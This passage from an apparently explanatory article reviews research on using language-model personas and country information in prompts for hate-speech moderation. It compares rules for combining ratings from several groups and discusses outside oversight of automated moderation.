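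Personas from the same corner also agreed with each other more than with personas from other corners, and the difference was greater for the larger model. On the 10,000 posts, the average kappa was 0.836 within corners and 0.826 between them for Llama 8B, and 0.878 and 0.840 for Llama 70B. The gaps were much wider on 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups, where the average kappa was 0.654 within corners and 0.562 between them for Llama 8B, and 0.583 and 0.414 for Llama 70B.

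Civelli and colleagues also compared personas from the far economic left and right on those Reddit posts. The dataset labels all of the posts as hateful, so the table shows how often each kind of persona was correct.

| Target of the attack | 8B, left | 8B, right | 70B, left | 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
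| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The smaller model's left-wing personas flagged more attacks regardless of the target. In the larger model, personas on each side were stricter than their opponents about attacks on their own side. Qwen2.5 32B showed a weaker version of this pattern. Civelli and colleagues conclude that larger models' judgments favor the persona's side and understate harm to its opponents.

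Llama 70B's right-wing personas fit that description, since they caught 76% of attacks on right-wingers and 41% of attacks on left-wingers. Its left-wing personas fit it less well, catching fewer attacks on conservatives than on liberals but about as many on right-wingers as on left-wingers. The comparison has no results without a persona, so it can't show how far either set of personas moved the model from its usual behaviour. It also includes no harmless posts, so a persona that treated every criticism of its own side as hate speech would have got a perfect score for those targets.

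These personas are extreme, and the study placed them by the models' own answers to a questionnaire, not by comparing them with real conservatives and liberals. A plain political label might have a smaller effect. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to suppose it had a certain political orientation and gave it 500 English posts. It labelled 53% of them hateful when posing as a liberal, 50% as an independent and 47% as a conservative. This is the order Civelli and colleagues' results would suggest. Even a six-point gap would mean that the liberal persona labelled 60,000 more of every million such posts hateful than the conservative one did.

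Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that operators can't identify which attributes will help in a prompt by checking which ones most affect people's ratings. On toxicity, the correlation between an attribute's influence on human ratings and its usefulness in the prompt ranged from −0.60 to 0.57 across five models, and none was significant. They argue that an attribute is more likely to help if its subgroups take the same words as signs of toxicity. If so, political profiles should be least reliable on topics where left and right react to different words, which are also the topics where operators would most want to use them.

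### Naming a country

National profiles look more promising, partly because platforms often know where a post came from. Much of the evidence uses CREHate, a dataset that *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced to compare English-speaking countries. Five people from each of the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa and Singapore labelled each of 1,580 posts, and each country's label was its majority vote. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

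Masud and colleagues tested two models across six datasets in five languages. On CREHate, a dataset labelled by raters in five countries, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the post was made in a given country, then compared the model's answers with that country's labels. The added sentence brought the answers of FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, closer to the raters' labels in all five countries. Results for GPT-3.5 were mixed. Personas based on gender, ethnicity, politics, religion or education made the models' labels more variable, and no persona worked well for every group. The researchers therefore advise platforms to add geographical information to prompts and to be wary of personas.

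The contrast is weaker than it looks because Masud and colleagues scored the two kinds of prompt differently. They compared each country prompt with that country's raters, but every persona with the majority label of all the raters. GPT-3.5's kappa with that majority was 0.61 with a liberal persona and 0.48 with a conservative one, which doesn't show whether the conservative persona matched conservatives.

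The country sentence was also usually false. Masud and colleagues attached each country in turn to the same 1,580 posts. Lee and colleagues had collected only 150 of these from Singapore, for example, and 980 came from an older dataset that mainly reflects North America. Accurate information about a post's origin therefore can't explain FlanT5's gain. The country's name may have led the model to draw on local norms, or the extra sentence may have made the model stricter or more lenient overall, which could bring it closer to all five countries at once.

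Something similar applies to prompts that named a post's language. When the prompts were in English, naming the language raised GPT-3.5's kappa with human labels from 0.24 to 0.37 for Hindi posts and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Arabic ones, even though the language was already evident from the posts. When the prompts were in Arabic, kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.31. However, the model had given no usable answer for 222 of the 500 Arabic posts when the prompt didn't name the language, and the study reduces kappa in proportion to such failures. If the model had answered all 500 posts no more accurately than before, kappa would still have risen to 0.25.

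Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each post was hateful "in" a particular country and scored every version of the prompt against every country's labels. GPT-4 matched Singapore's labels 74.7% of the time when the prompt named no country, 73.3% when it named Singapore and 73.5% when it named Britain. Naming the matching country did not improve accuracy for any of the five countries.

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) found a similar pattern with memes. For *Multi3Hate*, they had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China label the same 300 memes, each translated into the local language. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the model's answers were closest to the American labels. Adding one of the other four countries to an English prompt about the English memes made GPT-4o 3 to 4 points less accurate against that country's labels. When the memes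 were in the country's own language, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points, which could have been due to chance.

Fuller national and personal profiles did no better in later studies. Cai and Zafarani (*Seeing Hate Differently*, 2025) gave Llama 2 7B the backgrounds of CREHate's raters, including country and religion. Accuracy barely changed, from 57.2% to 56.8%, and F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.48. Giving the model a rater's past labels instead raised accuracy to 61.5%. On a related task, *From Anger to Joy* (2025) found that models with nationality personas matched people's emotions fairly well for joy and sadness but not for other negative emotions, which include anger and disgust.

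### Why place might still carry information

A country can be a fact about the post, like an author profile and unlike a rater profile. One of Bui and colleagues' memes says "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German raters considered it hateful. A wave of sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 set off a national argument about refugees. Someone who doesn't know this can't see what the meme implies about the people in it.

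Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, compared online hate in Singapore's English, Chinese and Malay discussions. The groups people attacked varied by language community (an association of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the moral language and emotions of the attacks varied much less (0.08 and 0.07). This suggests that a model that already recognises contempt may mainly need to learn who the local targets are and what people call them.

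A country name alone supplies none of that unless the model has already learned it and applies it. Local examples may help more. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested models on memes from six language communities and found that adding one example per label, chosen by native speakers, improved detection. Writing the prompt in the local language also helped some models, but it made GPT-4o mini flag harmless or sarcastic memes because they contained slang or aggressive words. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a related design, in which a model retrieves material supplied by the affected minority communities when giving feedback on insensitive speech.

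The headline figures also overstate the differences between countries. In CREHate, the labels of two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, while two panels of five raters picked at random from all countries matched on 81%. For the memes, the match was 74% between countries and 79% between random panels. Most of the disagreement between national panels would therefore appear between any two small groups of people, and no country profile could predict it.

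Following local opinion may be the wrong policy where opinion really differs between countries. Bui and colleagues found that American and Chinese raters gave the same label to only 42% of the memes about transgender people, though this was one topic out of 15. A platform that adopted each country's majority view would protect transgender users in one country from memes that it allowed in the other.

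### From several ratings to one decision

A platform that collects ratings from several groups still has to keep or remove each post. In CREHate, the countries' labels differed on 692 of the 1,580 posts. A rule that removes a post if at least one country's label is "hateful" would remove all 692, while a rule that removes a post only if every country's label is "hateful" would keep them all.

In a hypothetical example, a platform asks panels of Muslims, Christians and non-religious people about 200 posts that mention Muslims. Each panel votes on whether to remove each post. Later, trained reviewers apply the platform's written policy and find that half the posts are harmful.

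| Panels that vote to remove | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 2 |
| Muslims only | 25 | 15 |
| Christians and non-religious people only | 8 | 5 |
| Christians only, or non-religious people only | 7 | 18 |
| None | 10 | 60 |

The invented post about the mosque on Mill Road might belong in the second row, if the Muslim panel alone recognises it as hostile. A majority of panels would keep it, but a vote by the targeted group would remove it. A Muslim author's joke about fasting that offends only the Christian panel would be in the fourth row, and it would be removed only under a rule that lets any one group's objection remove a post.

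| Rule | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the panels | 42 | 7 |
| Targeted group decides | 25 | 17 |
| Any panel objects | 10 | 40 |

The majority rule has the worst under-detection and the any-group rule the worst over-flagging. Choosing between them means deciding how bad each error is. If missing a harmful post is $c$ times as bad as removing a harmless one, a rule's total cost is

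$$C=F+cM,$$

where $F$ is the number of harmless posts removed and $M$ the number of harmful posts missed. The majority rule is cheapest when $c$ is below about 0.6 and the any-group rule when it is above about 1.5. Between those values, the targeted group's vote is cheapest.

These cut-offs depend on how common harmful posts are. If only one post in ten were harmful and the panels' error rates stayed the same, the any-group rule would remove 360 harmless posts for every 100 harmful posts on the site. It would then do the least harm overall only if a missed attack were at least about 14 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The rule also removes more posts as the platform adds groups. If each panel wrongly objects to 5% of harmless posts, independently of the others, ten panels would remove 40% of them.

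Replacing the panels with personas adds another problem. If a model's personas differ only in strictness, as those of Llama 8B nearly did, the any-group rule follows the strictest persona and the majority rule follows the middle one, so choosing a rule only sets how strict the moderation is. Llama 70B's political personas differed in more than strictness, because each side caught more of the attacks on itself. A targeted-group rule would use the left-wing personas for attacks on liberals and the right-wing ones for attacks on conservatives. Nobody has shown how many harmless posts this would remove, and personas from targeted groups have performed poorly on other kinds of hate speech.

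Muhumuza and colleagues recommend asking real members of the targeted group, but warn that this exposes them to repeated abuse of their own communities. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental health support. Members of the group may also disagree with each other, as *IYKYK* found for reclaimed slurs, so a vote among them can override a minority within the group.

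Putting vote counts in the prompt and letting the model decide is risky, because false counts can change its decision. Masud and colleagues gave FlanT5-XXL invented figures for the percentage of annotators who had labelled a post hateful. The model labelled 56% of posts hateful with no percentage in the prompt, 45% when told that no annotators had done so, and 81% when told that all of them had. If the numbers came from user reports, an organised group could get harmless posts removed by reporting them together.

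### Who gets to see the choice

Jury learning at least requires the operator to state who sits on the jury, whereas a persona is one line in a prompt that users never see.

Outside scrutiny of language models in moderation is at an early stage. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research that will lead to guidance for all companies using these models. The Board, which reviews how Meta enforces its content rules, has had early, confidential access to the company's new enforcement system. The Board expects benefits such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also lists risks, including built-in biases and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

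The announcement doesn't mention demographic profiles, but it invites comments on preventing bias, telling users more about automated decisions, and testing and auditing these systems. What the audits measure will matter, because one that checked only overall accuracy would have passed every group of political personas that Civelli and colleagues used to label posts.
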